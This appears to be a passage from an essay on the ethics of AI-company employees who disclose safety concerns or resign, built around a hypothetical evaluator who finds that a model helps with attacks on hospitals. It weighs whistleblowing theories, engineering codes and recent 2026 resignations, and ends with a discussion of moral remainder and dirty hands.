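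Jing objects that the account relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. Jing's example is intelligence agencies, which are not open and are unlikely to become so. AI companies fall in between, since they have reporting channels but also many secrets. In the hospital case, the evaluator has used the channels and they have failed. Jing thinks responsibility then returns to the individual, who will need courage after all.

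Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu oppose a legal duty to blow the whistle because they think whistleblowing can't meet three criteria. Legislators would have to specify who should know what, keep the risk to the whistleblower small, and deal adequately with mistaken reports. The first is easy for the evaluator, who ran the tests, but it's unclear what the law should expect of a salesperson who overheard half a conversation in the lift. If the law punished that salesperson for silence, prudent employees would report every rumour they heard.

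A moral duty can be more flexible than a statute. We can say that the evaluator should report and the salesperson needn't, without writing a rule that settles every such case. The risk to the employee is harder to set aside, because reporting could ruin them whether the duty is legal or moral.

### What disclosure costs the employee

*Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites a study in which about two thirds of the whistleblowers interviewed had lost their jobs or had to retire, 84% had suffered severe depression or anxiety, and more than half had family problems. Whistleblowers who have suffered may be easier for researchers to find, so these figures may exaggerate the usual harm. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Daniel Ellsberg thinks that people who keep secrets for a living most fear being cast out by the group, and that they are right to expect it.

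Bouville complains that De George draws the line between "may" and "must" without considering the employee. He also thinks it inconsistent to call whistleblowing a duty and whistleblowers heroes, since heroes go beyond their duty. Anyone who believes that we must save lives whatever the personal sacrifice, he writes, could sell their house and send the money to starving people, but nobody does. He mocks ethicists who call whistleblowing a duty that other duties can override, saying this makes it "always mandatory except when it is not."

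The last complaint goes too far, because a duty can be outweighed and still be real. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to care for a sick child should still telephone. The charge of inconsistency isn't decisive either, because we can admire people for doing a duty that frightens them. But Bouville is right that the employee's own losses should count. He is also right that it is a kind of bad faith to say "I have a duty to my family" when one means "I don't want to lose my career," which is a respectable reason in itself.

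Counting those losses gives a clearer account of how disclosure can be permissible without being a duty. In the invented figures for the hospital launch, the expected benefit of disclosure was 500p, where p is the probability of harm, and 25 units counted against it, including 10 for the broken promise. Suppose the evaluator's own expected loss from retaliation is another 8. Then:

- Disclosure is permissible when its benefit exceeds the 25 units, which happens when p is above 5%.
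- It is a duty when the benefit exceeds all 33 units, which happens when p is above 6.6%.

Between 5% and 6.6%, the evaluator may make the sacrifice but doesn't have to. This range is much wider for someone with more to lose. An employee whose visa depends on the job might have an expected loss of 80 units and so would have a duty only above 21%.

If the evaluator's complicity in the launch means their own losses should count half as much, the gap narrows and the duty begins at 5.8%. This is a compromise between De George and Davis that probably neither would like. De George's official conditions don't mention the employee's losses, and Davis's don't mention the chance of success. But a theory that ignores either factor will sometimes require people to ruin themselves for no benefit.

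### Engineers whose bosses overrule them

Engineering codes can demand more of employees than De George does. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States, engineers whose judgment is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate." They must do so even without documents that would convince an impartial observer or evidence that the authority will act. But the rule doesn't mention the press, and engineers have to decide which authority is appropriate.

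The Association for Computing Machinery is more tentative. In its 2018 code, it tells members to report risks and adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, but that misguided reports can also do harm. Many AI evaluators belong to neither body, so these codes may not bind them, but the codes show what two professions thought they could reasonably expect of their members.

People sometimes cite NSPE's Case 82-5 to show that an engineer who loses an argument has no duty to continue it. An engineer at a defence company told his managers that a subcontractor's plans were poor and would waste money and time. They rejected his advice, and when he kept sending memos, they put a critical note in his file and then placed him on three months' probation. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review decided that he had no duty to go on protesting or to report the matter to the authorities, but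 had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience." The board warned that he might lose his job for it.

But nobody in that case claimed the plans endangered public health or safety, and the board pointed out that the code requires engineers to withdraw and report when there is such a danger. It stressed the limits of the case again in a later opinion, which TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces. So Case 82-5 would help an evaluator who thought the new model was a waste of money, but it would be little use to one who thought the model would help people attack hospitals.

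An earlier opinion on the Online Ethics Center's website is closer to the hospital launch. A company hired an engineer named Doe to study the waste it was discharging, and he told the company that the discharge would bring the water below the legal standard. The company paid him, ended the contract and asked him not to write a report. Doe later learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that the discharge was acceptable. The board decided that he had a duty to report his findings to the authority, and that doing so wouldn't disclose the company's technical processes or business affairs.

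A right of conscience can also be narrower than it sounds. In an opinion about an engineer called up by the US Army, NSPE's board described following one's conscience as a fundamental human right that no civil or military authority can remove. It then accepted that the engineer could raise concerns within the chain of command but generally couldn't resign or report to an outsider. Jing, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, argues that the powerful help to shape our consciences. An evaluator who has spent five years hearing that delays lead to deaths may feel no guilt about Friday's launch, so a clear conscience is weak evidence that staying silent is right.

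### Whom to tell, and how much

Boot distinguishes reports inside the organisation, reports to the proper supervisory authorities, and disclosure to the public through the media. He thinks the last raises the most ethical questions. An employee who has a choice should normally try a regulator before a newspaper. Officials may be able to demand documents, and they can hear the company's side before anyone else knows. If the evaluator is wrong about the filter, a regulator may find out in one phone call, whereas newspaper readers may still remember the story after a correction is printed.

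Regulators can also be slow. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, describes the case of Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where financial planners were giving harmful advice to elderly and vulnerable customers. Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the financial regulator to act, then went to the media in 2013. The bank fired the planners, and the media story helped bring about a national inquiry into the industry. But the bank had fired Morris too, his family left him under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder.

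Morris was right to try the regulator first, but customers were at risk while he waited. An employee who reports to a regulator should decide in advance how long to wait for it to act, based on how soon the harm will occur. Five years might be reasonable for a dispute about accounting, but the evaluator has about a day.

Going to the press is easier to defend when no other option is left. A Prindle Institute essay, published with *The Roe Leak*, suggests asking whether a leak serves a public good important enough to override the case against it, and whether it is the only viable way to achieve that good. The content of the leak also matters. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls the disclosure of state secrets a form of "political vigilantism," but thinks it may be justified when it is suitably constrained and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate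 about. The public has a good claim to know that a model can help someone attack a hospital, but that claim doesn't extend to the method.

A report to a regulator might read:

> I test AI models for a company that plans to release a new one on Friday. In 3 of 50 runs, the model gave usable help with an attack on a hospital network. The company is relying on a filter, but I can't find any test of the filter and the model together. I told the executive in charge on Monday and the board on Wednesday. I haven't enclosed the model's answers because they could help an attacker, but the company has them. I may be wrong about the filter. The safeguards team can tell you what it has tested.

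The evaluator's report names no colleague and doesn't describe the model's design or any way round the filter. The regulator will need the company's name, which the evaluator can give by phone. The last two sentences tell the official how to find out quickly if the evaluator is mistaken, and they make it harder for the company to dismiss the report as a grudge.

Before taking the matter outside, the evaluator should talk to a lawyer about which office has the power to act, which laws offer protection and which documents an employee may lawfully keep. *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the mechanical engineering society ASME, recommends documenting the problem before blowing the whistle. A dated note of each warning and each reply will usually be enough. A second opinion is valuable too, because any one of several insiders could wrongly decide to disclose. The evaluator can ask the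 lawyer, who can keep the matter confidential, or the other evaluators, who can do the same and already know about it. Telling a friend about the model would itself be an external disclosure.

Bok's point about accusation suggests that the evaluator should also give their own name, since people should be able to answer their accusers. The Prindle Institute essay quotes a harsher argument from the columnist Stephen L. Carter, who calls leakers liars because they go back to work the next day and let their colleagues go on trusting them. Carter has a point, but an employer who punishes honest reports has less right to complain about anonymous ones. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to give their name to the regulator and ask it not to share the name with the company.

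### When to skip the internal steps

Taken literally, De George's third condition would have required Boisjoly to reach Thiokol's board between about eleven at night and the launch the next morning. TU Delft's version is more realistic because it lets the employee stop before reaching the board when going further would be unreasonable, given the risk to others or to herself.

An employee would be justified in skipping a step if there is no time for it, if the person who would receive the warning already knows of the danger and is hiding it, or if a warning would give someone the chance to destroy the evidence or put the employee in serious danger. Expecting the executive to say no isn't enough, since emailing the executive takes ten minutes.

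Skipping one internal step doesn't justify skipping all of them. If the executive is hiding the results, the board may know no more than the hospitals do. When time is short, the evaluator can write to the board and call the regulator on the same afternoon, which gives the company a chance to act without making the patients wait.

### The hospital launch, step by step

The evaluator originally put the chance of serious harm at 4%. The executive's reply contained no test of the model and filter together, so the evaluator now thinks that 6% is closer. De George's conditions apply as follows:

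1. **Serious harm.** An attack on a hospital network could kill patients. But De George wrote of harm that the product "will" do, and 6% is a long way from "will." If the condition requires probable harm, the evaluator fails it and has no permission to go public. If a serious risk is enough, the evaluator passes.
2. **Telling superiors.** The evaluator did this on Monday.
3. **Exhausting internal channels.** The compliance team and the board have both read the warning.
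4. **Convincing evidence.** This depends on what the evaluator claims. The test report wouldn't convince an impartial observer that the launch will hurt anyone. It might well convince one that the company shouldn't release the model before testing it with the filter.
5. **Success.** A regulator might not manage to act by Friday, though hospitals could strengthen their defences if someone warned them. A 50% chance isn't strong evidence.

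So if a serious risk is enough to meet the first condition, the evaluator may disclose but doesn't have to. The invented figures lead to the same conclusion, since 6% lies between 5% and 6.6%.

The evaluator meets two of the conditions in Davis's theory, having learned of the danger through work and taken the job voluntarily. The next condition, that the launch is serious moral wrongdoing, is harder to judge. That description seems too strong if the executive has weighed the risk honestly and is mistaken, but not if the executive is gambling with patients because a rival might launch first. The evaluator's work must also contribute to the wrong. It clearly does if the company tells hospitals that expert evaluators have tested the model and leaves out what they found. It contributes much less if the evaluator refused to sign the approval and the company publishes the result.

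Davis also requires these beliefs to be true. If the safeguards team tested the filter on Tuesday and it worked perfectly, the evaluator never had a duty to disclose, even if nobody told the evaluator about the test. That may be correct, but the evaluator can't apply this requirement on Thursday afternoon, when they can only ask whether their beliefs are justified.

Suppose that no public authority has power over the model, so the evaluator can warn people only through the press. Going to the press makes the secret public, so assume the harm to others rises from 15 units to 30. Disclosure is then permissible if the danger is above 8% and a duty if it is above 9.6%. Whether the danger is that high depends on how often a regulator would have caught the problem without the evaluator's help. If it would have done so half the time, its absence doubles the danger from 6% to 12%, and the evaluator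 has a duty to go to the press. If it would have caught almost nothing, the danger stays near 6% and the evaluator should not go to the press. On Davis's theory, the missing regulator changes only whom the evaluator should tell.

**Imminent harm.** Suppose instead that the company has already released the model, and on Friday night the evaluator sees in the logs that someone is using it to attack a particular hospital. If the chance of harm is 90%, the expected benefit of a warning is 450 units, far more than the 33 that count against it. The evaluator must call the hospital at once, and can tell the executive afterwards or ask a colleague to tell them. The evaluator only needs to tell the hospital that it is under attack, not which model the attacker is using. Anyone else who saw the logs, including the researcher, would have the same duty.

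**Falsified results.** Finally, suppose it is Thursday and the company has sent the hospitals a safety report in which "3 in 50" has become "0 in 50." The model is no more dangerous, but the original report is now convincing evidence, and the hospitals are likely to act once they see it. Assume, then, that the chance that disclosure works rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The company is also using the evaluator's own work to deceive people, which is a reason to count the evaluator's losses at half. The duty then begins at about 3.2%, so the evaluator would have had to disclose even at the original estimate of 4%. Davis would require disclosure whatever the estimate, and Doe's case supports the same conclusion.

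The evaluator should still find out who changed the number. If a junior manager did it and the executive can send a correction by noon, the evaluator should tell the executive first. If the executive did it and the board won't correct it, the evaluator has a duty to tell the hospitals or a regulator what the tests found. This duty is narrower than a duty to expose the company, because the evaluator has to show only that the real number was 3 and can leave the hospitals to decide how worried to be.

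## Should the employee leave?

Suppose the company launches the model on Friday with an honest safety report and an untested filter. The evaluator has objected, escalated and perhaps called a regulator, and still works there on Monday. Resigning would end the evaluator's contribution to the company's future work and might warn other people, but the evaluator would lose the chance to influence the next launch from inside.

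### What resigning achieves

Resigning reduces some employees' complicity more than others'. The model runs continuously on the engineer's serving system, so the engineer contributes to the launch just by doing the job. Most of the evaluator's work makes launches safer, and the evaluator can refuse to sign one approval without giving up the rest. So complicity is a stronger reason to leave when an employee can't separate the harmful part of the job from the rest. Even then, the company keeps the work the employee has already done.

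A resignation is also evidence that something is wrong, and it is more convincing when the person loses something by it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there, giving up his shares in the company, though he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." He left the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

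Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. So his resignation is good evidence that a well-informed insider was frightened, but only weak evidence against any particular launch.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep developing AI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. If so, Amodei learned little from the resignation, and it mattered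 mainly because it informed everyone else.

An employee who leaves can't count on reaching everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before Coxon. According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike's posts therefore had about 6 million views, and most people who resign have a far smaller audience than he did.

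### Reasons to stay

Employees who stay can learn about the next danger and may be able to prevent it. An evaluator who resigns after testing one model won't know about its successor. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, once tried to get a semi-independent board for his company. When Google refused, he decided to earn its trust instead. He has said this puts you "at the table," where you can help decide safety issues as they come up.

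Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said and stayed. Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." These sound like reasons to leave, but they are also reasons for alignment researchers to stay, because someone has to find a method that works and the most advanced models are inside the companies. The argument for staying is much weaker for someone in Coxon's old job, which was to make the models more capable.

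The other common argument for staying is that a replacement would be worse. This is often true, but it means that employees should compare their effect with a replacement's rather than with that of leaving the job unfilled. Suppose the company makes four launches a year, each with a 4% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, for an expected 160 units a year. If the evaluator's objections prevent a tenth of that harm and a replacement's would prevent a twentieth, staying prevents 8 units a year, half of what the evaluator might claim. If hospitals also trust the company more because a respected evaluator works there, and this raises the expected harm by 5%, the additional 8 units cancel the benefit of staying.

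### Reasons to distrust those reasons

Nobody can measure these effects, and people who want to keep their jobs will tend to guess in favour of staying. Those who stay can't all influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, though each may believe they do.

People also get used to risk. Suppose the evaluator at first tolerates a 1% risk, then accepts a risk one-fifth higher at each launch. Each increase seems small, but after eight launches the evaluator is tolerating a 4.3% risk. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, may have been describing something like this. In his resignation letter, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most," and said he had seen it in himself as well as in the organisation.

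*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to change a decision from inside. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner, a research scientist, feared that this would include mass profiling of citizens and weapons that choose their own targets. He thought Google would ignore the resignations of 100 research engineers but might listen if a few nearly irreplaceable people were ready to leave. So he and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

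Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page framework with contract terms and a review body, and experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. In March he proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean didn't take this up. In April he sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. As far as Turner knows, they never did. Senior managers had assured him that Google wouldn't sign a deal for all lawful uses. On 27 April the press reported that it had signed one. The contract said that the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner left Google without another job lined up.

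Google's managers told staff that the arrangement was "a responsible approach to supporting national security." Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that Google needed to work with governments, and that its principles had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harms. Turner replies that a real principle rules out some actions in advance, so that nobody can justify them later because the benefits look large. He thinks the contract shows that being included in the discussions is worth very little, since the people who were included didn't get a single binding restriction.

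That conclusion is a little too strong. Dean had publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Google employees' participation made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company. Google also withdrew from a $100 million drone contest after an internal ethics review, though officially it cited a lack of resources. So people inside Google may have influenced some decisions, but the one Turner cared about most went against them.

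Turner's better argument is about credibility. If people promise never to support such weapons but stay when their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants those weapons, managers learn that they can ignore the next promise too. Dean did leave Google that summer to launch a start-up. Turner welcomed this but knew of no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

### Two lawyers who stayed

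In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, the legal philosopher Luban (2021) tests the case for staying against a much harsher example, the government of Nazi Germany. He says emphatically that today's demagogues are not Hitler. He reasons that if officials could do good by staying even in that government, people in less evil institutions can too.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that people who worked for the Nazi regime should have quit. She argued that obedience in politics amounts to support, whatever people privately think, and that the regime would have collapsed if enough of them had stopped working for it. Some said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She answered that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil."

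Luban compares her argument with the careers of two lawyers. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. He helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of their citizenship, and fought to narrow the definition of a Jew. He later claimed to have saved many thousands of people. Luban thinks he probably saved some, but fewer than he claimed. Lösener counted names on registers, assumed his advice had been decisive, and never explained what he did during the rest of his ten years in the job. He also assumed a fanatic would have replaced him, although his superior, who would have chosen the replacement, was partly on his side.

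Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start but worked as a lawyer in military intelligence, where he tried to make the army obey international law. He once argued alone against 25 others. A Nazi court condemned him to death in 1945.

Luban concludes that Arendt was wrong about both men, because they saved lives and kept their moral judgement. But he defends staying only if the person keeps trying to do some good or prevent some specific evil; private disapproval isn't enough. The person must also have room for manoeuvre, which Luban calls *Spielraum* and which requires allies or at least silent sympathisers. He writes that "It's time to exit" when these are missing.

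Luban also warns against always saving one's influence for later, a habit that James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War, called the effectiveness trap. He suspects that Lösener and Moltke avoided corruption because they kept acting. Someone who argues against a launch has to rehearse the reasons, and would be embarrassed to abandon them a month later.

Luban acknowledges that the cases of two remarkable men can't show how often staying works. Lösener would also have lost nearly all his power to help anyone by resigning, whereas an AI evaluator who resigns can test models for a government or advise legislators. Saunders argues that if all the talent goes to the AI companies, nobody else will be able to assess what they do. So it is easier to do good by staying at an AI company than it was by staying in a Nazi ministry, but staying is also less necessary.

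In *Response*, Prince (2021) replies to Luban that even admired governments commit atrocities, so refusing to serve any institution that does wrong would mean serving none. Prince would allow people to serve if the good they seek is urgent enough, if they don't confuse reducing an evil with committing a moderate amount of it, and if they don't think their good acts cancel the bad ones. Her example of the confusion is Abraham Lincoln. After the Dakota War of 1862, a military commission wanted to hang 303 Dakota men, and Lincoln reduced the number to 38. Prince argues that he was looking for an acceptable number of executions rather than identifying the guilty. An evaluator who cuts a model's rate of dangerous answers from 6% to 3% could make a similar mistake by coming to see 3% as an achievement instead of a danger.

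Newland (2021), in *Response*, recognised the dilemma from her time as a lawyer in the US Justice Department. Luban quotes her earlier reflection that if she had stayed, she would have been the kind of official who pushed for exceptions in the Nuremberg Laws and felt that this was better than nothing.

Under Luban's conditions, the evaluator in the hospital case can probably stay for now. The evaluator has objected, the board at least read the warning, and the other five evaluators may include allies. The evaluator has some room for manoeuvre if two of them would sign the next objection, but may have none if all five now avoid the evaluator.

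### Saunders's warning signs

Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, lists five signs that an employee can no longer uphold their own principles:

- Managers keep important information from you.
- The people with power shut you out.
- Bad decisions go uncorrected.
- You don't trust the people in charge to behave responsibly, and can't see how anyone holds them accountable.
- You don't see anyone seriously considering plausible alternatives.

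He admits that it is hard to know what to do in this situation, but thinks "the safest default option is to just leave."

A junior employee at almost any large company could see the first two signs in their first week. The signs mean more when they describe a change, such as an evaluator losing access to the safeguards team's results. Leaving is also safest mainly in the sense that it limits the harm the employee can help to do. It doesn't make patients safer if the replacement is less careful. Leaving is still a useful default because most people stay until they have a reason to go, and the default asks anyone who sees these signs to justify staying.

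In a comment under the essay, Saunders, or someone writing as its author, softened this advice. The commenter wouldn't fault an employee who thought the question through and concluded they had no real way to change anything, but considered it somewhat blameworthy not to think about the question at all.

### Deciding in advance

The best time to think about leaving is before a crisis, when the employee isn't tired, angry or two months from a large payment. Saunders wants competing companies to write down the conditions under which they would stop. Employees can do the same for leaving by answering three questions.

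Employees deciding what would make them leave should name events that other people could recognise. A condition like "if the company becomes irresponsible" is useless, because someone who has slowly got used to irresponsibility won't notice it. Turner, for example, began to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign. When Google signed, he knew that something he had cared about for months had happened.

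An employee who has decided when they would resign should have someone outside the company hold them to it, ideally someone who wouldn't mind an awkward conversation. It also helps to be able to afford to leave, as Joe Carlsmith intended when he joined Anthropic. Friends outside the company help too, because an employee who would lose their whole social life by resigning will find many arguments for staying.

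**What have I changed in the past year?** The employee should be able to name a decision that would have gone differently without them, not just meetings they attended. They should also ask a colleague whether that is true, since Lösener shows that people judge their own work too generously. A year without such a decision could just be bad luck, though. If each objection has a 10% chance of working, someone who makes four a year has about a 66% chance of changing nothing that year. The chance of changing nothing for three years is 28%, so after that long the employee should start to suspect that each objection has less than a 10% chance of working.

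The evaluator might write:

> I'll leave if I learn that managers have altered or hidden a safety result and nobody above them will correct it. I'll also leave if two launches in a year go ahead without an answer to my written objections. I'll review this on 1 June with Maya, who has a copy. I can change these conditions, but not in the month before a launch, and only after explaining the change to her.

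This tells Maya nothing confidential. It also means the evaluator needn't leave over Friday's launch, which is only the first to go ahead without a proper answer. Some conditions will turn out to be mistaken. An employee who learns something new should revise them, but should be suspicious if every revision lets the employee stay longer.

### Leaving quietly or publicly

Saunders first meant to leave quietly, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He changed his mind after OpenAI gave him its exit agreement. His concern was reasonable, because a public resignation can make managers suspicious of everyone who shared the leaver's views. But a silent resignation leaves outsiders to guess at the reason. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024, Time reported that nobody knew why. Leike left that May and said that safety had taken a "backseat"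 to new products, which gave people something to ask OpenAI about.

Two resignations in February 2026 show how much an employee's reasons for leaving matter. Sharma published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that the world was in peril from "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. That same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in The New York Times over the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that the money would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI says that it will label the ads and that they won't influence the chatbot's answers. In a few years, anyone can check whether Hitzig or OpenAI was right. It is hard to say what would prove Sharma's letter right or wrong, and Tech Brew was scathing about employees who "gesture vaguely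 at existential concerns" and disappear.

That is a fair criticism of vague letters as warnings, but not everyone who resigns is trying to warn the public. Notebookcheck reports that some critics thought Sharma might have had more influence by staying. Perhaps he would have, but nobody has a duty to an employer or the public to keep arguing internally forever, and a person may leave simply because they can no longer do the work honestly.

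An employee who leaves over a danger should at least give the executive and the board specific reasons in writing, which takes an hour and reveals no secrets. Going public makes more sense when the danger threatens the public and people inside the company have already refused to act. A public statement should say what the employee saw as well as what they fear, as far as confidentiality allows. Coxon admitted that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which made his warning easier to trust, though less dramatic.

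### What an employee takes with them

Resigning ends an employee's duties to do the job, but not the duties that come from what they know. Suppose the company had sent the hospitals a falsified report, and the evaluator had a duty on Thursday to tell them the real number. If the evaluator resigned that evening, the hospitals still wouldn't know it. Resigning first could also make the duty harder to carry out, because the evaluator would lose access to the executive and the test reports, and some whistleblower laws may protect only current employees. An evaluator in that position should usually report the real number before resigning, and talk to a lawyer before doing either.

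The promise of confidentiality also still holds after the employee leaves, with the same limits as before. Turner's essay shows what keeping it can involve. He quotes nobody's private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He also published his framework in a generic form that any company could use. He admits that he left out material that would have supported his case, and he tells readers to trust his descriptions less because they can't check them.

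A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. If the safeguards team fixes the filter in July, an evaluator who left in June won't hear about it, and could spend the autumn warning hospitals about a problem that no longer exists. Former employees should say when they last saw the evidence, and ask the company what has changed before repeating the warning.

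## What does it mean to act with a heavy heart, and is it required?

An evaluator who reports the test results to a regulator may be doing the right thing and still break a promise and get a colleague into trouble. People say that someone in this position should act "with a heavy heart", meaning that they shouldn't override a real duty lightly, even for a good reason. The phrase is ordinary English and doesn't seem to be an established rule of business ethics or of any AI company. Philosophers have discussed the idea mostly in connection with politicians.

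Joe Carlsmith described something close to a heavy heart when he explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly." Part of him was excited about the job, but another part "feels heavier." He also remembers a dinner with colleagues who made grants in global health, and how seriously they took decisions that would determine which children lived. A heavy heart doesn't have to involve guilt, since these colleagues had nothing to feel guilty about.

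### What a justified act leaves behind

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes someone who promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but breaks the promise to help accident victims. Ross thought the duty to keep the promise still existed, though helping was the stronger duty. The person should therefore feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the friend somehow. Da Silva discusses this view and a similar one held by Robert Nozick, on which an overridden duty can leave "traces" that call for compunction, compensation or both. Ignoring a trace can itself be wrong, as when someone who rightly broke a promise behaves afterwards as if they had never made it.

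Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that conflicts between duties differ from conflicts between beliefs. If two of my beliefs can't both be true, I can find out which is false and drop it. But if I can't fulfil both of two duties, choosing one doesn't show that the other was a mistake. A moral remainder is what I still owe, or fittingly feel, because of the duty I didn't fulfil.

Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, says it would be utterly unreasonable to feel uneasy about breaking a routine promise in order to save a drowning child. The person left waiting deserves an explanation, but can't reasonably complain after hearing it. In other cases, the victims can reasonably complain even after hearing the full explanation, because someone lied to them, bullied them or let them down. Williams thought this was especially likely when someone overrides a right for the sake of good consequences.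 Politicians can imagine benefits so large that they might violate people's rights "for the sake of an outside chance."

This describes the evaluator well. If the chance of serious harm is 6% and disclosure has a 50% chance of preventing it, the chance that disclosure will prevent harm is 3%. In the other 97 cases out of 100, the engineer who built the filter may go through an investigation that saves nobody. Disclosure can still be justified because an attack on a hospital would be much worse than an investigation, but the engineer would have a reasonable complaint.

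The political philosopher Michael Walzer made a stronger claim in the 1973 article that named the problem of "dirty hands." Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, explain that Walzer thought a politician's act could be justified and still leave the politician guilty of a moral wrong. One of his examples is a leader who orders the torture of a suspected terrorist to prevent bombings. Another is a decent candidate who promises school building contracts to a corrupt party boss in return for votes. In Walzer's view, good politicians admit their guilt instead of pretending, as bad ones do, that their hands are clean.

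Walzer later reserved the idea for threats to the survival of a whole community, such as a Nazi victory in Europe. The hospital launch doesn't meet that standard, though an employee who expects AI to cause human extinction may think their own launch does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* also warns against finding dirty hands everywhere. A politician who gives a job to a coalition partner instead of a better-qualified friend who wanted it has done something painful but probably not immoral. Similarly, an employee who has to annoy a manager needn't feel that they have done wrong.

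### Regret, guilt and remorse

Several feelings could make a heart heavy. In 1976 Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the death, but the driver will feel something more, because he caused it. Williams called this agent-regret. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he were comforted too easily.

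The philosopher Stephen de Wijze uses the term "tragic remorse" for the feeling that fits dirty hands. The driver did nothing wrong, whereas someone with tragic remorse has knowingly wronged another person and still thinks the act was justified. The feelings differ as follows, supposing that the evaluator's report harms the engineer who built the filter:

| Feeling | The thought behind it | When it would fit |
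|---|---|---|
| Regret | "It's a pity this happened." | A stranger reads that the engineer lost a promotion |
| Agent-regret | "I caused this, though it wasn't my fault." | The evaluator left out the engineer's name, but a careless official worked it out and leaked it |
| Guilt | "I did wrong." | The evaluator included the name out of spite |
| Remorse | "I wronged this person, and I wish I hadn't." | The evaluator sees what the spite did to the engineer |
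| Tragic remorse | "I wronged this person, and I would have to do it again." | The engineer's private remark was the only evidence, so the evaluator had to repeat it |

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, draws a simpler distinction between "guilty regret" and other regret. Sun (2025) quotes him defining guilty regret as regret for something you knew was wrong when you did it. He says he doesn't have it, because he expected AI to be mainly good, and with the same knowledge he would do the same again. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he does express regret, perhaps agent-regret, that he didn't think sooner about what would happen when machines became smarter than people.

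Hinton says he was ignorant of the risks, but many current employees can't say the same because they already know about them. His distinction also doesn't cover someone who knows they are failing a real duty and believes they have to, since that person is neither ignorant nor simply doing wrong.

### Can someone be guilty of doing the right thing?

Many philosophers think the idea of a justified wrong is confused. Kai Nielsen held that a person who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser one, and that they do nothing wrong by choosing it, even if they feel guilty.

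De Wijze (2022), in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?*, answers two arguments of this kind. One comes from the logic of duty. Applied to the evaluator, it goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluator ought to tell the regulator.
2. The evaluator ought to keep the results secret.
3. So the evaluator ought to do both.
4. But nobody ought to do what they can't do, and nobody can do both.

The conclusion in step 3 is therefore false, so one of the first two claims must be false. If it is the second, the evaluator had no duty of secrecy to violate. The other argument is that a judgement about what to do, all things considered, has already taken the promise into account. If the answer is still to disclose, nothing remains that could make disclosing wrong.

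De Wijze thinks the theoretical debate is inconclusive, and that what people feel in such situations should decide it. But feelings are weak evidence here. People who survive a crash often feel guilty about those who died, though they did nothing wrong. Nielsen could say that decent people train themselves to feel bad about breaking promises, so they still feel bad when a particular promise should be broken.

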